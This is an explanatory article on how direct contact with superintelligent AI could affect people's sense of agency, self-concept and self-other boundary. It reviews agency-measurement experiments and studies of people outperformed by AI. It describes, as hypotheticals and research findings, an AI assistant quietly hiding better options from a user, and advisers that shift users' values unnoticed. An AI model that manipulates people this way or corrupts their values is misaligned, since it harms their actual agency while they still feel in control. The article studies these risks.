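# How direct contact with superintelligent AI could affect human agency and identity

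## What direct contact means and what it could change

Direct contact with superintelligent AI would mean open-ended conversation with machines far more capable than people. Psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers have begun to ask how this could affect people's sense of control, their actual power over their own lives and their idea of who they are. The practical question behind this work is whether people should talk to a superintelligent AI directly or only through a filter on its output.

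No such system exists yet, but some people already work with machines that surpass them in their own field. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with the company's AI model, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov's proof relies on a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. NDTV's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims AI Helped Solve 167-Year-Old Math Puzzle* quotes Alpöge as saying that their roles changed after he guided the pair to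 the right setting, when Claude "began to leave me in awe". Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that he does not yet understand all the mathematics in the proof. He relied on a machine-written summary to describe Claude's part, and warned readers that the description "might make zero sense".

Alpöge went from directing the work to watching it, which may have changed his sense of agency, the feeling of causing one's own actions and their effects. He kept some actual agency because he could still choose the problem and stop, but he could no longer check the whole argument by reading it. As a new graduate he had said that his dream was to solve this problem, so the experience may also affect his self-concept, including what he thinks of his own ability. The self-other boundary is unclear to outsiders because he has not published his prompts, so nobody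 else can tell where his ideas end and Claude's begin. Nothing in the published accounts suggests harm, and he wrote that he and Claude "had a great time together".

### Superintelligence and direct contact

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans across nearly all kinds of thinking. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in Marcus, *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*). Good thought people would never need to invent anything after it, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. That condition already implies direct contact, because somebody has to listen to the machine's advice about its own control and judge whether the advice is sound.

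The Claude that Alpöge met is not broad enough to fit this definition. A system can outperform a prize-winning number theorist and still do badly elsewhere. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* cites two University of Sydney professors who call current AI hopeless at some things that any child can do. The definition also requires a wide margin, while some forecasters set a lower standard and use the word for AI that only equals the top experts in nearly everything.

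Direct contact is an open-ended exchange in which a person reads or hears what the system itself composes in response to what they say. Nothing fixes its replies in advance. Taking a medicine that a superintelligence designed is not direct contact. The patient depends on the system for the medicine, which may be bad, but the system cannot use it to flatter the patient, answer their doubts or pick the argument most likely to persuade them.

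The Riemann proof illustrates both positions. A day after Alpöge released it, the maintainers of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and the community behind Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct without conversing with Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran several independent checking programs over 17 million lines of code, using an inert export of the proof so that any malicious code in the original files could do nothing. Lean checks that the argument proves the statement at the top of the file, so people only had to read that statement and confirm that it is the Riemann hypothesis. This procedure is an example of an indirect interface, which is any arrangement that limits, checks or translates what a system produces before it reaches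 a person.

### Four things that contact could change

Writers on AI often use "agency" for both the feeling of control and actual control, and "identity" for both what people believe about themselves and where they see the boundary between themselves and everything else. Any of these four things can change while the others stay the same.

*Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), a study of tools for creative work, defines the sense of agency as "the feeling of being in control of one's own actions, and their outcomes". The feeling has an instinctive layer, which accompanies the act, and a reflective layer, in which the person later judges "I did that". *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) measures the two separately. Experimenters can ask people directly or use indirect signs such as temporal binding, in which people tend to judge the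 time between an action and its effect as shorter when the action was their own.

Actual agency is the power to form one's own aims and act on them. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes agency as the capacity through which people set and pursue everything else they value. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) say that an effective actor must be able to predict what an action will bring about and to make a difference to the world. They expect people who live among superhuman systems to lose much of their ability to predict, because nobody will be able to foresee what the systems' actions will do.

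Self-concept is what a person believes about their own traits, abilities and values. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026) reviews 102 papers on human-computer interaction and finds that the most common approach, taken by 59 of them, treats the self as a matter of psychological needs and abilities. People can overestimate or underestimate their abilities. The review describes an experiment in which people who overrated their own reasoning made too little use of an AI's advice and did worse as a result. It is therefore hard to judge whether losing self-confidence after contact with a more capable AI harms a person or corrects an overestimate.

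The self-other boundary is the distinction a person draws between their own thoughts, traits and acts and those of another. The review *AI-Mediated Self* orders relations between people and AI by closeness, from "Separated" to "Merged". An AI may remain a bounded tool outside the self, become part of someone's inner dialogue, or speak in their place. In the review's example, an applicant reads an essay that AI helped to write and feels that it does not sound like her. She still has the boundary, but an applicant who can no longer tell which sentences were hers has lost some of it. Whether that loss is harmful is open to argument, because on the extended-mind view in philosophy, the tools people think with can be part of their minds.

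### Feeling in control and being in control

Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to help her find a flat. The assistant knows her tastes from months of conversation and shows her three of the forty on the market. It leaves out two she would have liked better, because their owners pay it no commission. It has also predicted which of the three she will take. She compares them, asks sharp questions, turns two down and signs for the third, and at every step she feels that the decision is her own.

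Her neighbour asks a different assistant and gets all forty flats in random order, with the facts about each. When he asks about the leases, the answers are so far beyond him that he feels like a child, and he signs feeling that his opinion hardly counted. Yet nobody narrowed his options or pushed him towards one.

The neighbour's state of mind has real counterparts. Bownds (2026), who writes a blog on the mind, describes working with Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs programs on his computer. Although he gives the instructions by voice and the machine carries them out, he feels that he is in the presence of a superior intelligence and has less agency than he had imagined. This is one man's introspection, but it is consistent with the experiment in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, whose participants had no instinctive sense of agency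 over the outcomes of commands they gave to a computer.

Mitelut and colleagues offer a mechanism for the woman's case. On the theory they consider best supported in neuroscience, the brain predicts the result of an action, compares the prediction with what the senses report, and produces a feeling of agency when the two match. People are aware only of the result of this comparison, which doesn't check where their aim came from. They notice when somebody else moves their arm, but if somebody else has shaped their goal in moving it, the prediction still matches and they still feel in control. The theory grew out of research on bodily movement, where the comparison takes about a second, and applying it to a decision that someone considers for weeks is more speculative. Mitelut and colleagues note a rival theory for slower cases, in which people compare the outcome with what they consciously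 intended. That comparison wouldn't alert the woman to the influence either, since she got what she intended.

### Four routes

The simplest way a more capable system could affect someone is by outperforming them. A person sees the machine do better at something they prize and thinks less of their own part in it. This affects their sense of agency and their self-concept, but it can leave their actual agency unchanged. It can also happen without a conversation, for example to a number theorist who only reads in a newspaper that an AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis.

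A system influences people through what it says and leaves out. It can change what they believe, want or choose. People often hope for such changes, which is why they ask for advice. The form of influence to worry about is value corruption, a change in someone's values that they would reject if they could reflect on it undisturbed.

People may also delegate their judgement, accepting the system's decisions instead of making their own. Handing a tax return to an accountant or an AI is an exercise of agency. Any loss of agency comes from many such decisions adding up. Boudreaux thinks there may be no clear moment at which people lose their agency to AI, and that the loss could feel like convenience to them.

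The remaining route is to mistake the machine's traits or ideas for one's own. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, survey research on long-term chatbot use and report that a user's self-concept can drift towards the chatbot's personality, largely without the user noticing. They also report that people can lose the feeling that a result is theirs when they leave the core of the task to AI, but can retain it when they keep control of the central ideas. They also list gains: some people use chatbots to explore who they are with less fear of judgement, and some workers come to feel more competent and autonomous.

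None of these routes requires a hostile system. In the story about the flats, an assistant with no commission to earn might still have dropped the two better ones because the woman seemed tired of choosing. Mitelut and colleagues argue that this risk applies generally to intent-aligned systems, meaning those that do what their users intend. Such a system can either meet people's intentions or shift them towards something easier to meet, and they hold that optimisation will tend to favour shifting them. They argue that developers must therefore make preserving agency a separate goal, rather than rely on a properly aligned system to respect an implicit wish, such as the wish to keep one's freedom when asking for a cure for cancer. An unspoken wish is poor protection, in their view, when the system's own output helps to shape what people wish for.

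They also ran simulations in which simple learning programs took the place of people and the adviser was truthful and never coercive. Where the adviser could affect values, it changed goals drastically, even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences. This makes the drift a real possibility, but it does not establish their stronger claim that such systems will necessarily converge on it, and simulated learners are weak evidence of how far actual people would move. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* raises the same underlying worry that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding, and proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people.

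### The gap in the evidence

Nobody has studied people in contact with a generally superintelligent system, because none exists. In late 2026, AI can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, but OpenAI still describes superintelligence as a future development. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will match or exceed top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers that unlikely, while Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts say superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027.

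Researchers therefore work with stand-ins. Current chatbots hold open-ended conversations, but they do not surpass their users at nearly everything. Machines such as chess programs surpass everyone at a single task but can do nothing else. In other experiments, people only believe they face a superior machine. OwnYourAI's *Being Human in the Age of Superhuman AI* summarises one in which participants played a visual reasoning game against a purported AI. Participants it outperformed had a weaker sense of agency and less confidence in their ability at the task. Such a design isolates the effect of believing that one faces a better mind, so it cannot show what a better mind would do with its advantage.

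There is little research even on the stand-ins. Villa, Barth and colleagues (2025) screened 434 articles for *Whose mind is it anyway?* and found only 27 that examined agency in cognitive augmentation, the use of technology to extend human thinking. They also noted a lack of objective methods. Nearly 70 per cent of the papers in *AI-Mediated Self* date from 2024 and 2025, too recent for anyone to have followed users of the newest systems for many years. Denton and colleagues add that long-term effects are hard to attribute to a chatbot because so many other things influence its users in the meantime. Alpöge's case involved real work and a machine that really was superior, but the account comes from one man, who works for the company that makes the machine.

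### The questions to answer, in order

Direct contact with a superintelligent system could harm people's feeling of control, their actual power, their picture of themselves, or the line between their thoughts and the machine's. Anyone deciding whether to allow such contact has to identify which of these it could harm, and then work out how to measure that harm. A regulator who only asked users whether they felt in control would approve the assistant that hid two flats and reject the one that showed all forty.

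A measure makes it possible to ask what effects researchers observe in people who use today's systems, and then how those effects would change as the systems become more capable. An effect that is small now might grow, level off or give way to a different one. It makes sense to ask what an indirect interface would prevent, and what people would lose by using it, only after answering those questions. For example, the people who certified the Riemann proof gave Claude no chance to persuade them of anything, but they also came away with very little understanding of why the theorem is true.

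## How the sense of agency is measured

Psychologists measure the sense of agency explicitly, by asking people about the control they felt, or implicitly, through indirect signs such as temporal binding.

### Asking people

The simplest explicit measure is a single question after a task. In *Am I in control?* (Giersiepen, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025), 50 people steered a spaceship along a winding on-screen path and rated their control over it from 1 (none) to 7 (full). Their ratings fell, as they should, in rounds where the program distorted the effect of their key presses more heavily. But before each rating, they saw a good, neutral or bad verdict on their steering, and the experimenters had fixed the number of each in advance. Good verdicts raised the ratings and bad ones lowered them by more, regardless of how hard the steering was. A chatbot that praises its users might therefore raise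 their ratings without giving them more control. The effect of bad verdicts also varied with people's depressive symptoms and how strongly they believed that outside forces run their lives.

*The Sense of Agency Scale* (Tapal, Oren and colleagues, 2017) presents a questionnaire designed to measure people's general belief in their own agency rather than their reaction to one event. People rate 13 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Some statements express agency, such as "I am in full control of what I do", and others express a lack of it, such as "I am just an instrument in the hands of somebody or something else". The two sets correlate only moderately, so a person can feel both at once. When 91 of the 236 respondents answered again two months later, their scores correlated with their first scores at 0.78 for the positive statements and 0.74 for the negative ones.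 Because scores are this stable, the scale is unlikely to detect the effect of a single conversation with an AI, but it could detect a slow change over months of use.

Researchers can measure a person's sense of agency during a single episode with the Sense of Agency Rating Scale, which psychologists first wrote for people under hypnosis. *Non-hierarchical Influence of Visual Form, Touch, and Position Cues on Embodiment, Agency, and Presence in Virtual Reality* contains a version for any situation, with ten statements such as "I chose how to respond".

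### Timing a key press and a tone

Temporal binding measures the sense of agency without asking people whether they felt in control. In a typical trial, a participant presses a key whenever she likes, and the computer plays a tone after a short delay. She then estimates the delay, either in milliseconds or by holding down a key for as long as she thinks it lasted. The delay varies from trial to trial so that she can't settle on one answer. In separate baseline trials, a light replaces her key press, and she estimates the time between the light and the tone.

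Suppose a participant presses a key, hears a tone 500 milliseconds later, and judges the delay to be 430 milliseconds. Her error is the judged delay minus the actual one, 430 − 500 = −70 milliseconds. Researchers often take a negative error, meaning the delay seemed shorter than it was, as a sign that she felt she caused the tone, and a positive error as a sign that she didn't.

The error alone can mislead, because people misjudge short intervals for many reasons. Kong, Vernet and Farnè (2026) insist in *The sense of agency in near and far space* that binding is the difference in error between the active trials and the baseline. The table, again with invented numbers, compares the woman with a man who makes the same error.

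| | Actual interval | Judged after pressing the key | Judged when only watching | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 500 ms | 430 ms | 520 ms | 430 − 520 = −90 ms |
| Man | 500 ms | 430 ms | 430 ms | 430 − 430 = 0 ms |

Both people have an error of −70 milliseconds when they press the key. The man makes the same error when he only watches, so his error doesn't measure his sense of agency.

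*Decoding time from space* describes an older procedure in which participants watch a rotating clock hand and report where it pointed when they pressed a key or heard a sound. When the press causes the sound, they usually report a later time for the press and an earlier time for the sound than when each happens alone. This method shows which event's perceived time shifted, but it takes longer and interferes with any task that people have to watch.

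### A partner called Bobby

Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency*, used both implicit and explicit measures on the same people. A circle grew on the screen, and participants had to stop it with the space bar before it turned red. They lost points on every trial. They lost fewer the longer they waited, but they lost the most if the circle turned red.

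In some blocks of trials, participants worked alone to stop a growing circle. In others, a virtual partner with a smiling face, called "Bobby", could also stop it. Bobby was a simple program set to act on 30 per cent of trials, and only after the circle had passed 80 per cent of its full size. In baseline blocks, the circle stopped by itself. A tone sounded when the circle stopped, and the circle changed colour 600 to 1,000 milliseconds later. Participants reproduced that interval by holding down the space bar, then rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100.

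The second experiment used slightly longer gaps and added blocks in which Bobby watched but could not act. Le and her co-authors ran both experiments online. After excluding people with unsuitable screens or too few key presses, they analysed 123 of the 142 recruits in the first experiment and 102 of the 110 in the second. They calculated binding as the judged interval divided by the actual interval, so a lower ratio means stronger binding.

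| | Felt control (1–100) | Judged ÷ actual interval |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: circle stops by itself | 32.1 | 1.10 |
| Experiment 1: alone | 68.7 | 0.98 |
| Experiment 1: Bobby can act | 63.5 | 0.91 |
| Experiment 2: alone | 71.6 | 0.89 |
| Experiment 2: Bobby only watches | 69.7 | 0.87 |
| Experiment 2: Bobby can act | 62.0 | 0.84 |

People felt less in control when Bobby could act than when they worked alone, but their binding was stronger, which is usually taken to mean a stronger sense of agency. The figures for both conditions come only from trials in which the participant stopped the circle and Bobby did nothing, so the possibility that he might act was enough to produce both effects.

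Le and colleagues think the two measures pick up different processes. While the circle grows, a participant has to guess whether Bobby will step in, which makes her own decision harder and spreads the responsibility. She notices this when she later rates her control. They suggest that binding reflects an automatic link between an act and its effect. Binding may have grown stronger because participants now had a real choice between pressing and leaving it to Bobby, or because the brain works harder to separate its own acts from someone else's when either could have acted.

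The evidence is stronger for the fall in felt control than for the change in binding. A Bayes factor measures how many times better the data fit a real difference than no difference. Across the two experiments, it exceeded 1,000 for the ratings of control but was 3 for binding, the conventional minimum for support. The ratings also differed clearly between the Bobby who could act and the Bobby who only watched, while binding differed too little to show that the effect came from his power to act.

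Even so, one measure can fall while another rises. A company that tested its AI assistant with binding alone might report that the assistant strengthened users' sense of agency. A competitor that asked the same users for ratings could report the opposite, even if both companies ran their tests correctly.

### Giving a computer an order

Unlike Bobby, which worked beside people, AI agents more often work for them. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* describes two experiments on this kind of relationship. In the first, with 35 participants in the analysis, a key press caused a beep, a synthetic voice then spoke a direction, and a square moved that way. Participants estimated one of three intervals: from key press to beep, from beep to voice, or from voice to movement. They underestimated the first, were about right on the second and overestimated the third.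 The researchers concluded that the sense of agency faded step by step and had gone by the time the square moved.

The second experiment, with 47 people in the analysis, dropped the beep because it made the sequence of events unnatural. Participants pressed a key, the computer's voice said "left" or "right", and a ghost moved to win or lose ten points. They underestimated the time between their key press and the voice, but not between the voice and the ghost's movement. On this measure, they had a sense of agency over the computer's response but not over the final outcome.

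Participants' explicit judgements depended on which command they gave. When they pressed an arrow key to choose the direction themselves, they mostly said that they had caused the movement. When they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random, they mostly said that they had not, whether they won or lost points. The type of command made no detectable difference to their time estimates. People could therefore judge that they had caused an outcome even when their time estimates showed no sign that they instinctively felt they had.

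Neither experiment had baseline trials in which participants only watched, so by the standard of Kong and colleagues, both experiments measured errors rather than binding. The researchers also corrected the errors statistically for interval length. Errors corrected this way normally average about zero over a whole experiment, so intervals that seem too short must be offset by others that seem too long. The safest conclusion is only that time seemed shorter after a person's own key press than after the computer's command.

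The researchers doubt whether a result involving a ghost and ten points carries over to personal agents or remote surgery. They advise building in moments that make people stop and consider their responsibility, since people may not feel it instinctively. An agent that spends a week on a task puts many more steps between the order and the outcome than these experiments did.

### Agency or only causation?

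The case for using temporal binding to measure agency depends on how binding changes when people stop acting voluntarily. *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* recounts an early experiment in which magnetic stimulation of the brain triggered the movement, and the interval between the movement and its effect seemed longer instead of shorter. Tapal and colleagues cite an aircraft navigation task in which binding varied with how much people felt they controlled the system by hand. In other research, coercion weakened binding even though people carried out the action normally.

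Critics reply that binding may only show that people see one event as the cause of another. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* (2024) cites studies in which binding appeared whenever cause and effect were linked, even with intention held constant, and lists predictability and attention among other possible explanations. Binding also disappeared when experimenters led people to believe that the two events had no causal connection, as one would expect if it tracked causation, so the early findings don't settle the matter.

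Kong and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations in virtual reality. Participants pressed a button to light a bulb, had the experimenter press their finger down on the button, or watched the bulb light up with no press. If binding depends on intention, the voluntary press should produce more binding than the forced one, but Bayes factors favoured no difference. Both kinds of press made the interval seem shorter than watching did. Other laboratories disagree about whether voluntary and involuntary movements produce the same binding.

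This objection is weaker against the experiment with Bobby than against the one with the ghost. A participant who stopped the circle caused the tone whether or not Bobby was there, so causation alone doesn't easily explain why binding changed, though attention might. In the ghost game, one interval began with the participant's own act and the other with the computer's. A difference between the two could reflect agency, bodily movement or a clearer sense of cause and effect.

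These experiments are also hard to apply to AI use because the delays in all of them lasted between 150 and 1,250 milliseconds. A chatbot may take longer than that to begin its answer, and the decision that follows may take a week.

### Help with thinking

Most methods for measuring the sense of agency come from research on bodily movement, and they have rarely been applied to machines that help people think. Villa and colleagues screened articles for a review and found none that both considered the sense of agency and dealt directly with technology meant to improve thinking. They widened their criteria to include neighbouring fields such as virtual reality and electrical muscle stimulation, so their final count of 27 articles overstates how much research exists on such technology. The closest match was a beanie that sends sound and weak electrical currents to the brain to help its wearer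 fall asleep. Their search covered two databases and ended in 2023, so it misses most research on today's chatbots.

Most of the 27 studies that measured agency used questionnaires, often with a single question. Only one used temporal binding. In that experiment, a program helped people move a mouse pointer to a target, and their sense of agency persisted with mild help but fell sharply with medium and strong help. The reviewers suggest that help with thinking may have a similar threshold, but they found no studies that had looked for one.

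Villa and colleagues propose that brain activity could be used to measure the sense of agency continuously during a task. They reanalysed recordings from 27 people playing a card game who, in one condition, had been falsely told that an AI was sharpening their minds with inaudible sounds. Two bands of brain waves differed between the conditions, and the researchers interpreted this as a loss of agency. But their results section reports lower power without the supposed help, while their discussion reports lower power with it. They also did not ask the players how much control they felt. The recordings show that believing in the help changed brain activity, but the change could as easily reflect attention as agency.

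### Deciding as an act

Pressing a key is a poor model of choosing a career with an AI's help. In *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, Kong (2026) argues that the field has concentrated on what comes after a decision. She distinguishes the experience of making and committing to a decision from the experiences of moving one's body and causing an effect in the world. In her view, deciding is a mental act with its own sense of agency. Someone who silently decides not to send an angry letter has done something and can feel that they did it, even though they haven't moved or changed anything outside their head.

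The proposal includes no new data, but it has some support. In a 2021 experiment that Kong cites, participants reported about as much agency when they believed a thought had triggered a sound as when they believed a movement had. Some people with schizophrenia, by contrast, feel that somebody else has put their thoughts into their heads. People can apparently gain or lose a sense of authorship over their thoughts without any movement.

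Kong predicts that suggestions from an AI will weaken the feeling of having decided but not the feeling of having caused the outcome. She would test this by comparing choices that people make unaided with choices they adopt after an AI has urged or framed them. The result would bear on the earlier story of the woman whose assistant hid two flats from her. On the theory that Mitelut and colleagues favour, the brain doesn't check where an aim came from, so her feeling of having decided should survive, but if Kong is right, it might weaken. An experiment with open suggestions could not settle the woman's case, however, because participants, unlike her, would know that the AI had tried to sway them.

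Researchers also lack a good way to test this idea, because a purely silent decision involves no movement or tone and so gives them nothing obvious to time. Kong says the method for studying such decisions has yet to be developed. For now, researchers would have to rely mainly on asking people whether a decision felt like their own.

### Testing someone who works with a far more capable system

If a city planner spent six months working with a system that plans far better than she does, measuring the effect on her sense of control would take more than one comparison. She would have to do similar work alone, with the system watching, with a partner about as good as herself, and with the superior system. Bobby lowered people's sense of control without being clever, so a fall in her ratings might come from having any partner who can act. Only comparing the last two conditions could show what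 the system's superiority adds, a question that experiments on losing to a supposedly superior AI have begun to address.

The planner should rate separately whether she set the goal, chose the plan and brought about the result. She should do this before anyone tells her how well the plan worked, because praise or criticism would shift her answers. Researchers could also measure temporal binding when she presses a key and the system responds at once, provided they include baseline trials and report the result alongside her ratings instead of averaging the two. Giving her the Sense of Agency Scale before and after the six months would show whether her general belief in her own agency had changed, but only if planners who never used the system also completed it.

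Researchers would need to test her actual agency in a way that doesn't depend on her feelings. She could write down her priorities before she uses the system. With her general consent beforehand, the researchers could randomly choose some sessions in which the system leaves out a plan that fits those priorities well. They would then see whether her choice changed, whether she asked about the missing plan, and whether her ratings fell. In other sessions, they could check whether the plan changes when she overrules the system.

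The researchers can only plant influences they can think of. A far more capable system might find others, and a planner who noticed every planted omission could still miss those.

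## What being outperformed by a machine does to people

Evidence on how people react to being outperformed by a machine comes from experiments in which participants believe an AI has beaten them, and from Go, chess and mathematics, where machines have overtaken some of the best human experts.

### Losing to a supposed AI

Schaap, van de Sande and Schraffenberger (2024), in *Outperformed by AI*, reported from Radboud University in the Netherlands that interacting with a "superhuman" AI changes how people see themselves. A later paper, *Being Human in the Age of Superhuman AI*, describes the experiment with a visual reasoning game mentioned earlier. After the game, a screen told people that they had won or lost against the supposed AI and showed completion times, which the experimenters had made up. Participants rated their sense of agency, their self-efficacy (how capable they believed they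 were) and their anxiety about AI. A summary by OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI consulting, gives these averages:

| | After winning | After losing | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of agency | 5.00 | 4.06 | below 0.001 |
| Self-efficacy at the task | 3.63 | 3.30 | 0.008 |
| General self-efficacy | 3.73 | 3.80 | 0.531 |
| Anxiety about AI | 2.34 | 2.40 | 0.706 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if winning and losing had the same effect. By the usual threshold of 0.05, losers felt less agency and felt less able at the game than winners did, but they did not think less of their abilities in general.

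The effect size for the sense of agency is d = 0.59, which psychologists usually call medium. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. Here the averages differ by 0.94 points, so the standard deviation must be about 1.6 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 72 per cent of the losers scored below the average winner, but a randomly chosen loser would still have felt more in control than a randomly chosen winner about one time in three.

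OwnYourAI describes the gap as a 19 per cent reduction, but the experiment compared losers only with winners. It had no group that played without hearing a result, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from losers feeling less in control rather than winners feeling more. In Giersiepen and colleagues' spaceship experiment, which had no opponent, praise and criticism alone shifted ratings of control.

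Losing did not make people more anxious about AI on average. OwnYourAI does report an indirect effect: losing lowered people's sense of agency and their confidence at the task, and people who scored lower on these were more anxious. Participants answered all the questions after the game, so it is uncertain which caused which. Existing anxiety about AI may have made people feel less in control.

### Losing to a person

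Losing to anyone can be unpleasant, so an experiment that isolates the effect of a machine's superiority also needs people who lose in the same way to an opponent they believe is human. If these people felt just as little control, the Radboud result would reflect failure in general. Researchers can't assume the answer. Zhou (2025) reviewed 162 studies that compared people's interactions with artificial agents to matching interactions between two people. People were less generous and less morally engaged towards the artificial agents, and attributed less responsibility to them.

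*When people are defeated by artificial intelligence in a competition task* (Yokoi and Nakayachi, 2021) made the missing comparison between losing to an AI and losing to a person, although it did not measure the sense of agency. Everyone in its three experiments lost to the same simple program, which some participants believed was an AI and others believed was another participant. In the first experiment, two students sat on either side of a curtain and took turns removing coloured sticks, and whoever took the last stick lost. A player who knows a method based on binary numbers can always win from certain positions, and the program always started from one of them. The other two experiments took place online and used a row of ten coins, and the program had the winning first move.

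Participants then rated how much their loss was due to their own ability, their own effort, their opponent's ability or luck. Their explanations did not differ detectably between the two kinds of opponent. The Japanese participants in the first two experiments mostly blamed their own ability, while the Americans in the third put slightly more weight on their opponent's.

The experimenters also asked whether people wanted to play the same opponent again:

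| | Would play the AI again | Would play the "human" again |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: 58 Japanese students | 35% | 33% |
| Experiment 2: 311 Japanese adults | 34% | 42% |
| Experiment 3: 125 American adults | 53% | 44% |

Only the difference in the second experiment was statistically significant. (The percentages here come from the paper's head counts, because its own table swaps two of the figures for the third experiment.)

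These results suggest that people explain losing to a machine much as they explain losing to a person. But the experimenters discarded a lot of data. In the second experiment, they removed people who failed an attention check, understood the winning method or saw through the set-up. They also removed those who realised that their "human" opponent was a computer, which could exclude people only from the human group. Half of the AI group remained, but only 29 per cent of the human group, so the remaining participants in the two groups may have differed in more than what they believed about their opponent.

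In two later experiments with more than 1,100 people in total, Yokoi and Nakayachi used games that mixed skill with luck. Participants thought they were about as likely to beat the AI as a human opponent, yet they were less willing to face the AI again. People may get less out of beating a machine, since pessimism about winning doesn't explain their reluctance.

Defeat can also change how people see the machine. *Emotionless competition at work* (2025), from HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, describes an experiment in which 797 people imagined tying with or finishing behind a human or AI opponent in a poker tournament. Participants were generally more willing to work with the AI than with the person on an unrelated task. But when the AI had outperformed them, they trusted it less and even thought it less competent. The paper attributes this to envy and threatened self-esteem,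 which human rivals also provoke. Real defeats might affect people differently from imagined ones, but the result is a reason not to assume that people will defer to an AI that outperforms them.

### Effort and conformity

People who lose to a machine may also try harder. In two studies from 2020, participants believed an artificial agent had done better or worse than they had, first on a task that required them to suppress an automatic response and then on an intelligence test. Those who thought the agent had outperformed them did better afterwards, provided they did not feel threatened by it. According to Such Science's *Machine vs human IQ test*, participants who felt threatened were also more likely to believe that such systems could improve and would beat them by more next time.

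This does not contradict the Radboud experiment, because someone who has lost confidence may concentrate harder. The benefit might not last if people keep losing, though. Futurism's *New Research* reports an experiment in which repeatedly losing to a robot demoralised people, and one participant described feeling "very stressed".

A machine that seems superior can also change how people act when they work alongside it. In *"Superhuman" Robots in Teams*, Sharan, Peter and van Straten (2025) had 260 people meet a social robot that either displayed augmented cognitive abilities or did not. People conformed more to the augmented robot. The study also varied whether the person and the robot depended on each other, but this made no difference to conformity.

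Following a partner who knows more is often sensible, so greater conformity does not in itself reduce people's actual agency. It does if they also follow the robot when it is wrong, or on matters where its special abilities give it no advantage.

People may not notice when they are conforming to an AI's views. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) includes interviews with people who had made moral decisions after seeing the views of an AI or of other people. Those who had read an AI's reasoning treated it as a guide to the right answer, but did not feel that they had given up their agency. One said, "I felt that the authorship was mine". Some participants who had disagreed with a human group described anxiety and pressure. An AI that gives good reasons may therefore change someone's decision while causing less of the discomfort that would alert them to its influence. Other participants dismissed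 the AI's authority, and one considered themselves "unquestionably superior to AI".

### Comparing creative work

AI can raise people's self-confidence when they believe they are superior to it. *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?* (Reich and Teeny, 2025) reports seven main experiments and four supplementary ones, with 6,801 people in total. Participants saw the same jokes, poems, pictures or stories, but some believed an AI had made them and others believed a person had. Those who believed it was an AI were more confident in their own ability to do the same kind of work.

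In one experiment described in *Artificial confidence?* (Dolan, 2025), people were more willing to write a story after reading one labeled as AI-written. In another, people wrote cartoon captions and rated their own more highly if they had just read one labeled as AI-written, but outside judges found their captions no better. The gain in confidence appeared whether the caption they had read was good or bad. It disappeared when people read a factual explanation of rain instead of a creative story.

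Reich and Teeny explain this through social comparison, the habit of judging one's own ability against other people's. Participants thought AI was less creative than people but at least as good with facts. They compared themselves with AI's general reputation more than with the work in front of them, so the caption's quality didn't change the effect. The experiments compared work labeled as AI's with work labeled as a person's, so they can't show that seeing AI's work makes people more confident than seeing no work at all.

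An effect that depends on reputation can also reverse. Dolan reports follow-up studies in which people's confidence changed when the researchers described an AI as having emotional depth or authenticity. If people came to regard AI as the better artist, the same comparison should make them less confident. People's confidence today would then be a poor guide to how they would feel beside a superintelligence.

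### Rivals and helpers

Most people use AI to get something done rather than to compete with it, and they may welcome a helper more capable than they are. In *The New Social Image* (2026), about 50 people judged how AI at work affected workers' belief in their own ability. A more competent AI raised that belief, though competence explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in scores. An AI that acted more on its own initiative lowered it. This suggests that a capable machine undermines confidence less when the person still takes the lead.

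*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) draws on 51 regular chatbot users, many of whom felt that AI had increased their agency. One American was relieved to have help with data analysis but worried that he was making himself obsolete. A German lawyer feared that other people would think her lazy for using AI. The researchers deliberately recruited people who had made AI part of their daily lives, so the sample would not have included anyone who felt diminished by a chatbot and gave it up.

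### Go and chess players

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Lee retired in November 2019, aged 36, and told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best player in the world, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He had also fallen out with South Korea's Go association, so AI may not have been his only reason. Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost all five of his formal games to an earlier version of AlphaGo in October 2015. He later advised DeepMind and said that playing the program had made him a better player.

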